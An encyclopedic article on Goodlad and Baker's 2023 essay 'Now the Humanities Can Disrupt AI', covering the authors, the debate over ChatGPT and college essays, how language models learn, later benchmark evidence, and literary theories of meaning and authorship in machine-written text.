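# Lauren Goodlad and Samuel Baker's essay "Now the Humanities Can Disrupt 'AI'"

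## The authors and the debate they entered in 2023

*Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"* is an essay by Lauren M. E. Goodlad and Samuel Baker, two scholars of British literature. It appeared on 20 February 2023 in Public Books, an online magazine where academics write for a general readership. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than three months earlier. Goodlad and Baker argue that today's machine "intelligence" bears little resemblance to human thought, and that people compare the two mainly because of marketing hype, technical obscurity and public ignorance. They also argue that ChatGPT does not make humanistic work unnecessary, so educators should stop trying to eliminate it and claim a say in what the technology companies are planning.

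Hype here means claims about a technology that exceed the evidence and serve those who sell it.

### Goodlad and Baker

Goodlad is a professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers University in New Jersey who specialises in the Victorian period. She leads Critical AI @ Rutgers, a group that has brought together computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and literary scholars since 2018. She is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Critical AI*, according to Critical Inquiry's biographical note *Lauren Goodlad*. The journal's first issue came out in autumn 2023, some months after the essay. She told the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences in *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort* that by "critical" she means research with enough judgment to ask the relevant questions, and that the word need not mean negative or even sceptical.

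Interviewers keep asking Goodlad why a Victorianist should study AI. In the Rutgers interview, she pointed to Francis Galton, the Victorian who coined the word "eugenics", and credited him with linear regression, a basic method for predicting one quantity from another. (This is roughly right. Galton gave regression its name, but Legendre and Gauss had published the underlying method of least squares before he was born.) In University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), she focused more on economics. She sees the AI industry using data to repeat the nineteenth century's enclosures of common land, railway and oil monopolies, and speculative bubbles.

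Baker is an associate professor of English at the University of Texas at Austin. His first book, *Written on the Water*, argues that Wordsworth, Coleridge, Byron and Arnold modelled the modern idea of culture on Britain's command of the sea. He helped found the executive team of Good Systems, a large research programme at the university, whose *Project Leadership* page lists him as its chair for 2020–21. He also led a Good Systems project with a media scholar and a game designer, *Bad AI and Beyond*, on how films and fiction shape public beliefs about AI. His faculty page lists informatics and causal inference alongside Romantic poetry and the gothic.

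Goodlad and Baker had both worked on AI for years before ChatGPT, though from English departments. Goodlad has relied on computer scientists for the technical side, including Matthew Stone, with whom she later edited a special issue of *Critical AI* on chatbots.

### How a language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns in its training data.

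To train the model, developers first collect text, much of it from the internet. A program splits the text into units, each a word or piece of a word. It feeds the model a run of these units and hides the next one. The model calculates a probability for every unit in its vocabulary, and the program checks the probability it gave the unit that actually came next. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that govern its calculations, to make that unit more likely. It repeats this process over the whole text.

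In an invented example, a model predicts the next word after "The toddler drank from the" by giving "cup" a probability of 60 per cent, "bottle" 25, "tap" 10, and all other words together 5. If the training text continued with "bottle", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. A small change to the weights might raise the probability of "bottle" to 26 per cent, which would reduce the penalty to about 1.35. When the finished model writes, there is no hidden word to check against. The program typically draws a word according to the probabilities, so that "cup" comes up about six times in ten, then adds it to the sentence and runs the calculation again. Nobody tells the model what a cup is, and whatever its weights hold about cups is there because it helped with prediction.

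Computer scientists call this process "learning". In *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide for university teachers, Goodlad and Stoerger (2023) object that the word misleads outsiders, because it means only adjusting weights to improve predictions. They class it, along with "understands" and "thinks", as anthropomorphism, which is describing a machine in words for human mental life.

A model with this training alone makes a poor assistant. Asked a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore add a further stage:

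1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model on them.
2. Raters compare several of the model's answers to the same request and rank them.
3. The developers fit a second model to the rankings, so that it can score new answers roughly as a rater would.
4. They adjust the chatbot's weights until its answers earn higher scores.

ChatGPT's helpful manner and its refusals come largely from this stage. Goodlad and Stoerger stress how much hidden and badly paid labour goes into it, and argue that this labour makes AI seem more intelligent than it is. Chatbots do depend on this labour, but the ratings mostly determine which answers they give, while their fluency and range of subjects come from the first stage. Since 2023, developers have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check without a rater.

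### The alarm of the winter of 2022–23

On 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, The Atlantic published Stephen Marche's *The College Essay Is Dead* (2022), whose title became the slogan for the alarm over ChatGPT. Marche opened with a paragraph on "learning styles" from an essay that Mike Sharples, a professor in Britain, had generated with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Sharples thought the essay was of graduate standard. Marche, who used to teach Shakespeare, leaned toward a B+ for the paragraph and said it read like filler, "but so do most student essays".

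Marche then argued that the humanities were in no condition to cope with software that could write essays. Their departments judge undergraduates by essays and award doctorates for dissertations, so if software can do much of both, they lose their means of telling who has learned anything. The number of English majors had already nearly halved between the 1990s and 2017, and history enrolments had fallen by 45 per cent since 2007. Marche blamed much of this decline on humanists themselves. He wrote that they had answered fifty years of technological change with "soft suicide", continuing the same self-critique as in 1979 when they should have been explaining why language, style, history and ethics matter.

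Marche was as critical of engineers as he was of humanists. He wrote that Sam Bankman-Fried boasted of not reading books, that Elon Musk struggled with the idea of parody, and that Mark Zuckerberg would have done better to study the regulation of pamphlets in seventeenth-century Europe than Caesar Augustus. In Marche's view, engineers do not see that interpretation and free speech raise real questions on which people can be ignorant. He ended by calling for the two groups to work together, since computer scientists would need philosophy of language, history and ethics, and humanists would gain tools for settling who wrote a disputed play or filling gaps in damaged texts.

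Marche was right about assessment, and teachers had to deal with the problem at once. His account of the decline is less well supported. He gives figures for the fall in enrolment but no evidence that scholarly self-critique drove students away, and the drop in history begins just before a financial crisis, when many students had reason to choose a degree that would lead to a job. His timetable also soon proved wrong. He predicted that students would take two years to discover the technology, professors three more to notice and administrators another five to act, but Rutgers had guidance for its teachers within the year.

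Other teachers responded quickly, in different ways. In a column for the American Historical Association (2023), dated 7 February, the editor of its magazine made fun of the "panicked commentators" and called the concerns misplaced. A teacher writing in The American Scholar's *Words, Words, Words* thought the obituary for the college essay came late, because after three decades at a public university he was meeting fewer and fewer students who could write a declarative sentence. Another, on the History News Network, defended the essay because writing one forces the writer from confusion toward clarity. That defence holds even if a machine can write as good an essay as the student, which may be why it has aged better than predictions about what the software could not do. Aarthi Vadde (2024), in *Inside and outside the Language Machines*, remembered reading countless articles that winter that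 pronounced the college essay dead or very much alive.

Goodlad and Baker's essay came out two weeks after the historians' column. Like Marche, they wanted humanists and engineers in the same conversation. But Marche saw the technology as "the future of language" and told humanists to catch up with it, whereas Goodlad and Baker wanted humanists to dispute that description. Marche had also written that the tradition of the essay was about to be "disrupted from the ground up", while in Goodlad and Baker's title the humanities can disrupt "AI".

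It is uncertain whether Goodlad and Baker had Marche in mind. Goodlad's slides for a July 2023 library webinar, *Critical AI Literacy*, include one headed "Really, Atlantic Monthly?", but the magazine had also published Daniel Herman's "The End of High-School English" in the same week as Marche's piece, so the heading may not refer to Marche. In the slides that follow, Goodlad says that people will in time find good uses for some chatbots, but that college writing is not one of them because it exists to teach research, expression and critical thinking.

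### Goodlad's letter of 2021

Much of this position predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Goodlad wrote a letter, *AI and the Human*, to PMLA, the journal of the Modern Language Association, the main professional body for literary scholars in the United States. She was replying to an editor's column by Wai Chee Dimock (2020), *AI and the Humanities*, which reported on a session with four Microsoft researchers at the association's convention. Goodlad thanked Dimock for starting the conversation, then asked how literary scholars were supposed to judge such presentations when the loudest voices on AI belonged to very profitable companies and to start-ups looking for investors.

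She answered partly by distinguishing narrow from general intelligence. Current systems are narrow. They find patterns in huge amounts of data and excel at particular tasks, whereas general intelligence, like that of humans, can handle many. A program can translate French without understanding it, she wrote, and beat the best Go player without any sense of what winning is. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, she added that narrow AI cannot ask "Why?" or "What if?"

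The distinction suited a Go program very well but a language model less so, and by the end of 2022 the fit was poor. Marche reported that one family of models was writing academic prose and rhyming verse, and that an associate professor in Toronto rated ChatGPT above the average MBA on questions that combined several fields. One can still deny that such a system understands anything, but that is different from claiming that it is narrow, and the letter conflates the two.

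Dimock had cited a newspaper column in which a start-up promised that within five years AI would write screenplays "better than human writing". Goodlad replied, correctly, that GPT-2, the OpenAI model in question, was nowhere near this. She thought future programs might answer factual questions consistently or produce something like a Wikipedia article out of existing Wikipedia articles. She underestimated them. Within two years ChatGPT was writing passable essays on subjects its users made up on the spot, although it lacked the factual consistency she had listed among the easier achievements.

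Goodlad's account of language models drew on a paper that had just become famous, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell. They used "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model as a device that recombines likely word sequences without understanding them. Readers find meaning in the output because they are used to fluent sentences coming from a person. The four also objected to building ever larger models, because training them uses a great deal of energy, the data sets are too big for anyone to document and contain the prejudices of the internet, and the race for size draws research away from methods that need less data and leaves the field to the richest firms. Gebru, then a leader of Google's ethics team, lost her job in the dispute that followed Google's demand that she withdraw the paper. Goodlad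 wrote that Google fired Gebru; the company maintained that it had accepted her resignation.

The criticisms about energy, data and market power do not depend on the "stochastic parrot" label, since a model that understood every word could still be wasteful, biased and owned by a monopoly. But the label is much better known than the rest of the paper and has drawn most of the opposition. The literary scholar Ted Underwood reads it as a dismissal by researchers frustrated that imitating a vast and varied record had worked so well. He compares it with the more positive view of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others that AI is a "cultural technology" that passes on patterns of human behaviour and is comparable to libraries or the printing press.

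The 2023 essay most resembles the political half of Goodlad's letter. She accepted that AI could increase inequality, concentrate power or harm living things, but asked whose interests are served when public discussion breeds fear of the future and technological determinism, the belief that a technology's course is fixed and society can only adapt. She thought talk of Terminators crowds out questions that voters could decide, such as whether to spend public money on roads for driverless cars, or whether companies may use software that scores a job applicant's face. If chatbots ever replaced schools, she wrote, it would be because "democracy failed". This is a good argument against resignation, but it is weaker against people who have their own reasons to fear the technology, because a fear can be well founded even if someone benefits from it.

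Goodlad closed by suggesting that the association invite Gebru next, or another critic such as Joy Buolamwini or Meredith Whittaker. In a reply printed with the letter, Dimock agreed and added Ruha Benjamin, who writes on racial profiling by algorithm, and Shoshana Zuboff, whose "surveillance capitalism" is an economy that depends on predicting what people will buy. Most of the reply is about how social media feeds that reward attention spread extremism and falsehood. Dimock did not address what Goodlad had said about language models, but agreed with her that humanists "need to be at the table" and should learn as much about AI as they can. Goodlad and Baker used the same image in February 2023, when they urged educators to claim a seat at the table where "tech entrepreneurs are already making their pitch".

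## The essay's argument and how its claims about AI have held up

### The argument

Goodlad and Baker open *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"* with a toddler, who can tell a kangaroo from an elephant after only a few examples and knows that a real animal is different from its picture on a sippy cup. They write that the statistical models behind "AI", including ChatGPT, have "no such ability" and need vast computing power and thousands of pictures of every object, from many angles and against many backgrounds, to process the visual world even modestly well.

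Goodlad and Baker deny that machine "intelligence" is much like human thought, for reasons that are partly biological and partly social. The human brain evolved over 500 million years to make sense of a world full of different things, and a child learns among other people and has feelings about them. A model has neither advantage, but it has the scrapable internet, which no toddler will ever "effectively memorize". Enthusiasts and alarmists who compare the two, they write, mistake prediction for intelligence and large datasets for knowledge and experience. Because of these differences, they think educators have more to gain from cutting through the hype than from trying to kill ChatGPT.

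The argument is strongest as a warning against inferring too much from a good piece of writing. When a student hands in a competent paragraph on the causes of the First World War, the teacher can assume that the student has read something, could answer a follow-up question and would notice a flat contradiction. In people these abilities usually come together. If a model became fluent in a different way, they may not, and a reader can infer little from one good paragraph about what else the system can do. This version of the argument does not depend on finding something specific that models cannot do.

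But Goodlad and Baker go further and join three claims. They say that models learn differently from people, that models lack certain abilities, and that models do not make humanistic work unnecessary. Each step from one claim to the next needs another premise. Learning differently implies lacking an ability only if the human way of learning is the only way to get it, and a pocket calculator divides better than a child without having learned long division as a child does. A missing ability keeps humanistic work necessary only if the work depends on that ability and models continue to lack it, and very little scholarship depends on being able to tell a kangaroo from a cup.

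### How much models and children need to learn from

The claim about learning has the best support, although the kangaroo example conflates two kinds of system. In February 2023 ChatGPT could not process images. The "thousands of examples" fit an older type of program, the image classifier, which developers typically trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2021 OpenAI had trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures. It could sort ImageNet's photographs about as well as a standard classifier without having trained on any of the labelled examples. After that much training, a model may need only a few examples of something new, or none.

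One could say the same of the toddler. If half a billion years of evolution prepared the child's brain, then "a few examples" covers only the last stage of the child's preparation, while "thousands" covers all of the model's. This objection is fair but limited, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. That is far too little to pass on a stock of experience comparable to a training set, so evolution must mostly contribute a way of learning.

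The difference is easier to measure in language. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) noted in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Goodlad gave a larger figure, telling University of California Press in August 2026 that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the datasets behind current models. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would read about 2.6 trillion words in that time, or 26,000 times the child's 100 million.

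Models may not need so much data. Warstadt and colleagues ran a contest for models trained on no more than 100 million words, and the winner beat models trained on trillions on the contest's tests. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a small model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Neither model comes near a child's command of language, but a good part of what Goodlad and Baker attribute to biology and the company of other people can be learned from fairly small amounts of ordinary data.

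The essay's phrase "effectively memorize" is wrong as a general description of what language models do with their training data, and so is "near memorization", which Goodlad used in a 2026 interview. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion units of text, which would fill tens of terabytes, but the version with 70 billion weights takes up only about 140 gigabytes. Such a model can reproduce long passages from famous books that recur often in its training data, which matters a great deal to their authors, but it is too small to store most of the text it was trained on.

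### What models still get wrong

Goodlad and Baker contrast machines with toddlers using the example of a cup with a kangaroo on it, which a machine might fail to recognise as a cup. The worry was reasonable at the time. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. But any leading chatbot that accepts pictures can now recognise the cup as a cup, so Goodlad and Baker were wrong to treat a weakness of particular systems as a lasting difference between machines and toddlers.

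Vision, however, is still where models do worst on tasks that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to a model several times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When a model had to get a whole family right consistently, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and one of the weaker models scored less than 20 per cent.

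Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 times in 100, with its errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89 times in 100. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore tests known weak spots and cannot show how often models fail at everyday questions.

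Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 questions, or 58 per cent, included a picture, so pictures caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of the errors, and miscounted objects made up 23 per cent. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered helped far less with pictures than with text.

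*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) comes closer to the kangaroo on the cup, because its tasks call for visual judgements that people make without thinking. On their first attempts at 522 of these tasks, 24 models failed 8,573 times, or about two times in three. The researchers labelled the main cause of every failure. In a fifth of the failures, the model had mistaken what an object was, who a person was or what that person was doing there. With still images, 15 per cent of the failures came from treating things that overlap in the flat picture as if they lined up in real space. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason, which would not happen by chance. Another team, in *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses. They had filtered out ambiguous questions and checked the answers and the visual evidence, so that a wrong answer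 would more likely reflect poor perception than a misunderstood task.

With text, very little is left of the claim that models lack abilities which ordinary people have. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them with a trick in them. Its team used to present it as a test on which people without special training beat every model, and gave the score of the best one, Claude Fable, as 81.9 per cent against 83.7 for people. They have since struck that claim out. (The human score came from nine participants, so a lead of two points never meant much.)

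Mathematics is the hardest case for Goodlad and Baker's argument. The recent gains that Kelly and colleagues list at the edge of what models can do include AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation by Alpöge (2026) of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The generalised version extends it to a wider family of functions. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had found a proof before, so no model could have memorised one from the internet. "Predictive analytics" may still describe how such a system began its training, but it no longer describes much of what the system can do.

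The proof does not show that the machine thinks as a mathematician does. Developers train these models on far more problems with checkable answers than any person could work through, so the models still learn differently from people. The essay's warning about inference also still applies. Kelly and colleagues point out that models capable of advanced mathematics fail at tasks that people consider routine, an unevenness that researchers call the "jagged frontier" and that would baffle a teacher who saw it in a student.

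### Goodlad on the pace of progress

Goodlad's interview with University of California Press appeared three months before Kelly and colleagues published their exam. The interviewer said that AI was evolving incredibly quickly. Goodlad replied that some of the most powerful companies in history were doing their best to create that perception, because they depend on it to appear inevitable.

She gave several reasons. Technology companies mythologise version numbers, and she and Stone had mocked this in 2024 by subtitling their special issue "Beyond Chatbot-K". When GPT-5 finally came, it was one of OpenAI's least impressive launches. The hype had then moved on to "reasoning" models, which she described as slower and more costly statistical inference that compares possible outputs, and to "agentic" systems, which connect a language model to other programs. Running these systems often costs considerably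 more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace. She added that she still stood behind almost every sentence in the 2024 issue.

She is right that a version number measures nothing, and a disappointing launch is good evidence against a company that promised a great one. But the case for rapid progress does not rest on version numbers. A computer can check a proof regardless of who paid for it, and the SimpleBench team had a strong incentive to keep a headline that flattered people. Her account of reasoning models also leaves out the main point, which is that they write out long intermediate working before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that more of this working brought much larger gains on text and symbols than on pictures. She gave no figures on cost, and a system can improve quickly while still being too expensive to use.

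*Humanity's First Exam* adds little to the evidence against her. The best models of November nearly always answered questions that models from the spring had gotten wrong, but the five earlier models included small, cheap ones, and a question qualified if any one of them got it wrong even once.

Her confidence in the 2024 issue is easier to understand given what she objects to. Much of the interview is about models trained on people's work without permission, exploited data workers, energy and water use, and the power of a few very rich men. These objections remain true as the models improve, and some become more urgent. She also allows that pattern-finding in good data can help with climate science, radiology and drug development, and that chatbots may have a place in some auditing, or in computer science teaching once students have the core skills. The evidence goes against her only when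 she discusses the models' abilities rather than the companies' conduct.

The essay also blames companies, obscurity and ignorance for the habit of comparing machines with people, but that habit is older than the industry. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program. Neither marketing nor ignorance of what the program was explains her reaction. Goodlad's later essay *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* gives a better account, in which firms deliberately exploit this "ELIZA effect" to keep users engaged and make money from them. On that view the tendency comes from people rather than companies, so better public information would help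 less than the 2023 essay implies.

### Whether humanistic work is still needed

A case for humanistic work that depended on what models cannot do would now be weak. The blog essay *Can the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?* describes how critics keep changing the test. They cite a missing ability as proof of a fundamental limit, then decide the skill was never important once a model has it. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Perlow describes a similar response from his poetry friends, who concede that models can write poems on demand but insist that the verse lacks style, emotion, creativity "or something". Changing the test can be honest. Chess programs, for example, showed that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than it seemed to. But a critic who has had to change the test several times would be wise to find another argument.

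Other arguments for the essay's conclusion do not depend on the toddler comparison. Someone has to judge whether a fluent reading of a poem or translation of a medieval charter is any good, and take responsibility if it is not. Better models produce more such material, so they may well increase the need for people who can judge it. A historian makes a related case in *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, calling it untenable and foolish to ignore AI's effect on humanistic work, because translating, sorting and classifying words are central to what language models do. The historian's examples include reading old handwriting and translating archaic languages. The historian reaches Goodlad and Baker's conclusion but rejects most of their reasoning. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) closes by discussing why scholars should resist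 the "extraction" of humanities research by computer science, a worry that makes sense only if computer scientists have some use for that research.

These arguments show only that the work is worth doing. It could still be "unnecessary" in the sense that no one will pay for it. A publisher may replace its translators with a model and accept worse translations because they cost less. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, doesn't address this problem. It presents the models as collaborators that need not replace scholars, and lists saving time and resources on large bodies of data as one of their benefits. A university could use that saving to attempt bigger projects or to employ fewer people.

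### Leonard's objection

Owen Leonard raised a different problem, about the position of critics like Goodlad and Baker. In *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey of American projects for a centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Leonard (2024) found that critical AI has a "somewhat paradoxical relationship with tech boosterism". Its scholars stake their credibility on the claim that the models are less revolutionary than their promoters say, but they rely on public excitement about the same models for attention and funding. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, awarded $2.72 million to five new research centres, about half a million each. Leonard warned that this interest in the field was tied at least partly to an economic boom that might not last.

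The two positions are compatible, just as a doctor can think a popular diet is useless and still gain readers from its popularity. But a scholar whose standing depends on AI being overrated has a reason to discount evidence that it is not. Goodlad's remark to Rutgers that "critical" need not mean negative or even sceptical offers a possible answer. A field that took this literally could report a machine's success as readily as its failure and lose nothing by it. The 2023 essay does not quite do so, since the opening it sees for the humanities depends on something AI cannot do.

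Leonard's remedy is "technospecificity", which means studying particular technologies, such as a chip design or a model's architecture, instead of "AI" as the public discusses it. He suggests that scholars begin by writing "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". The transformer is the type of network that ChatGPT uses. Goodlad partly agrees. She says that "AI" today is a marketing label, not the name of a specific technology, and she and Baker put it in quotation marks throughout their opening. Yet they later use a fact about image classifiers as evidence about a text-only chatbot, a mistake they would have caught by following Leonard's rule.

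Specific claims about the technology can still become outdated, however. Goodlad's 2021 letter was quite specific about what GPT-2 and its successors could not do, and that part was out of date within two years. An equally specific account of how a transformer turns text into probabilities for the next word would still be accurate.

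## Whether language models mean what they write, and who the author is

*Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"* opens without a theory of authorship. Goodlad and Baker come closest with a joke in which a toddler corrects someone who has mistaken the kangaroo on a cup for a real animal ("No silly!"). They add that no statistical model ever said such a thing. This is weak as a claim about output, because ChatGPT would have typed the toddler's sentence for anyone who asked. They presumably meant that no model would say it to correct someone, as the child does. Goodlad later took up that difference on her own and asked whether words that nobody wanted to say can still mean something.

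### Signifiers and signs

Goodlad set out her view in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, an essay for the University of California Humanities Research Institute, and more fully in a 2026 article in the journal *Representations*. Both use terms from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures founded structuralism. Saussure divided the sign into the signifier, which is its form, such as the sound or spelling of "tree", and the signified, which is the concept that goes with it. Langue is the system of signs that speakers of a language share, and parole is what people say and write with it. Saussure studied langue and set parole aside.

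When Goodlad summarised the article for University of California Press, she said that language models train on signifiers but not on signs, so they process the word "tree" in millions of sentences without ever learning the concept. She wants literary critics to turn from *langue* (language as a system) to *parole* (language in use), because people usually speak or write when they have something they want to say. She calls this impulse the "desire to say", a literal translation of *vouloir-dire*, the ordinary French for "to mean", which she takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. A person who writes from this desire is a writing subject.

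She also draws on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, whose *Using Language* (1996) builds on J. L. Austin's philosophy of speech as action. Clark treats a conversation as something two people do together, like playing a duet. The speaker makes sounds and the listener attends to them; the speaker presents words and the listener identifies them; the speaker means something by the words and the listener recognises it; the speaker proposes something and the listener considers it. Each step needs both people, so a sentence on its own is only part of the action.

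The claim about signifiers is the weaker half of this theory. Saussure compared signifier and signified to the two sides of a sheet of paper, which nobody can cut separately. He also thought that a word's value depends on its neighbours. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, whereas "sheep" covers less because English also has "mutton". Much of that difference is visible in text alone, since "mutton" turns up near "roast" and "sheep" near "field", and a model has to capture such patterns to predict words well. Goodlad comes close to granting this in a note, where she writes that models resemble langue less than they resemble the linguist Zelig Harris's "distributional hypothesis" that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Developers now also train leading models on pictures and sound, so "signifiers only" no longer describes the data.

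In another way, the word is too generous, because, as Perlow points out, the units a model works with include clusters of letters such as "dv" and "ug", which mean nothing to a reader.

### A letter of condolence

The point about the "desire to say" is easier to defend. In an invented example, Ruth's mother has died, and her friend Daniel writes to her, "I keep thinking of your mother's kitchen. I'll come on Thursday." In Clark's terms, Daniel wants Ruth to recognise that he is grieving with her, and he proposes a visit that she can accept or put off. He has lied if he has never seen the kitchen, and he breaks a promise if he stays at home on Thursday.

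Suppose instead that a company's chatbot picks up the death notice and sends Ruth the same words without anyone reading them first. She understands them just as well, but nobody remembers the kitchen or plans to come. Ruth would probably feel cheated if she found out. On Goodlad's theory, this is because she had taken the letter as something a person did for her.

The theory has more trouble explaining a common practice. Daniel doesn't know how to say what he feels, so he asks a chatbot for the words. He thinks of the kitchen as he reads them, then signs the letter and posts it. He means what the letter says, just as people mean the verse in a shop-bought card, even though its writer never heard of Ruth's mother. One party can therefore compose words that another means, and the desire to say something can attach to words that already exist.

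In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Goodlad's main example, a machine called the versificator composes popular songs with no human help, and a woman hanging out washing sings one so tunefully that Winston Smith finds it almost pleasant. Goodlad focuses on an earlier scene, in which Smith sits down to start a forbidden diary and finds he has forgotten what he intended to say. She compares this with opening Microsoft Word in August 2025 and finding the company's Copilot chatbot on her blank page. Smith risks his life to be a writing subject, whereas Microsoft, she writes, was recruiting her to be "a generative AI user".

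Here she worries more about whether people will keep working out for themselves what they want to say than about whether Copilot's sentences mean anything. Orwell's scene also gives her a reason to speak of desire rather than intention, because Smith writes the most dangerous sentence in his diary, "DOWN WITH BIG BROTHER", over and over without planning to, while his mind is elsewhere.

### Meaning without an intending author

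Many literary scholars think this approach starts in the wrong place. The "stochastic parrots" paper had defined meaning as something people convey to each other on purpose. Underwood (2021), in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, replied that historians could not work with that definition, because they find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. His example from computing is "Unreal Engine", the name of a program for building video games. People who made pictures with OpenAI's CLIP found that adding the phrase to a request gave the result a consistent, cartoonish look, although nobody had decided that the phrase should mean this. It had that effect because so many captions in the training data include it.

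Two years later, Underwood (2023) made a bolder version of the argument in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, part of *Again Theory*, Critical Inquiry's online forum on language models and intention. He argued that the models vindicate what French theorists taught in the 1960s. Roland Barthes had described a text as a space in which earlier writings "blend and clash", and Michel Foucault had denied that discourse unfolds from a thinking subject. Underwood enjoyed the irony that humanists schooled in Foucault were now supporting a paper that grounds language in individual intention, just as computer scientists were reluctantly giving up that idea.

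Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, has made the case at greatest length in *Language Machines* (2025). He argues that most theories of meaning assume words ultimately get their meaning by referring to things. A language model has only the relations between words, yet it produces language. Weatherby concludes that language is first a system, and that reference is one of the uses people make of it. He told Manley in an interview about the book that the output is "real language", and he dismissed the critics' phrase "synthetic text", saying that all text is synthetic. He uses the term "remainder humanism" for his opponents' habit of admitting that a machine can do something, then insisting that people do it "better or more truly".

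This is a strong argument against the view that form alone could never yield coherent prose. Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, quotes at length an example from Weatherby that also shows how a critic can use the theory. A model described Adorno and Horkheimer's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* accurately, but when describing a book about Adorno by Weatherby's colleague Matthew Handelman, it kept bringing in the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that few people write about Adorno and mathematics together, and that many of those who do, including far-right writers on "cultural Marxism", bring up social construction. The mistake reveals an association in the culture that no one set out to express.

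However, it does so in roughly the way that spots reveal measles. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished that kind of meaning from what a person means by a remark, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Weatherby keeps a version of this distinction. In Farrell's account, he says that a model can write poetry but only a person can write a poem, because a poem combines poetry with an intention.

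Perlow applies the argument to people. He thinks it is a small mistake to see consciousness behind machine-written text, and a bigger one to suppose that our own subjectivity has nothing to do with the mechanical side of language. People also produce fairly predictable sentences out of what they have read. Much of a condolence letter, for example, is stock phrases. But Daniel still commits himself to turning up on Thursday when he uses such phrases, so the two letters differ even if people are partly mechanical.

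Goodlad's own co-editor, Matthew Stone, disagrees with her. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) see no need for a new theory of meaning, structuralist or otherwise, because they think a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots. People have communicative intentions, but their words can differ from what they intend. A guest who wants the sugar but absent-mindedly asks for the salt has still asked for the salt. If words keep their meaning when they don't match the speaker's intention, it is easier to see how they could keep it when there was no intention. Stone and Stojnić add that calling the output meaningful does not endorse it or the technology. A critic could accept their view and keep all of Goodlad's complaints about the companies.

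### The poem on the beach

At the opposite extreme, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in their 1982 article "Against Theory" that a text's meaning is simply what its author intended. The 2023 forum took its cue from this article. Knapp and Michaels imagined someone walking on a beach and finding a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the next stanza beneath it. The walker can credit an author, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or attribute the marks to erosion, in which case they only look like words. Michaels has returned to this scene in many later works, according to *What if?*, another critic's reply to him. Katz (2023) notes in *Presence in Language Learning Models* that, on Knapp and Michaels's view, a chatbot's texts are not really texts, and people who find meaning in them are under a delusion.

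Knapp and Michaels' defenders most want to block the view that the audience decides whether a text means something. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* criticizes two legal theorists, Collins and Skover, who would extend free-speech protection to robots' output because the listener finds it meaningful and perhaps useful. Ruth's second letter is a difficulty for that test, because she stopped finding it meaningful when she learned where it came from, even though the words were the same.

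But a wave is a poor analogy for a language model. Lines of Wordsworth appearing in the sand would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas a chatbot writes passable English every time because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of writing that people did mean. The choice between "author or accident" doesn't cover text produced this way.

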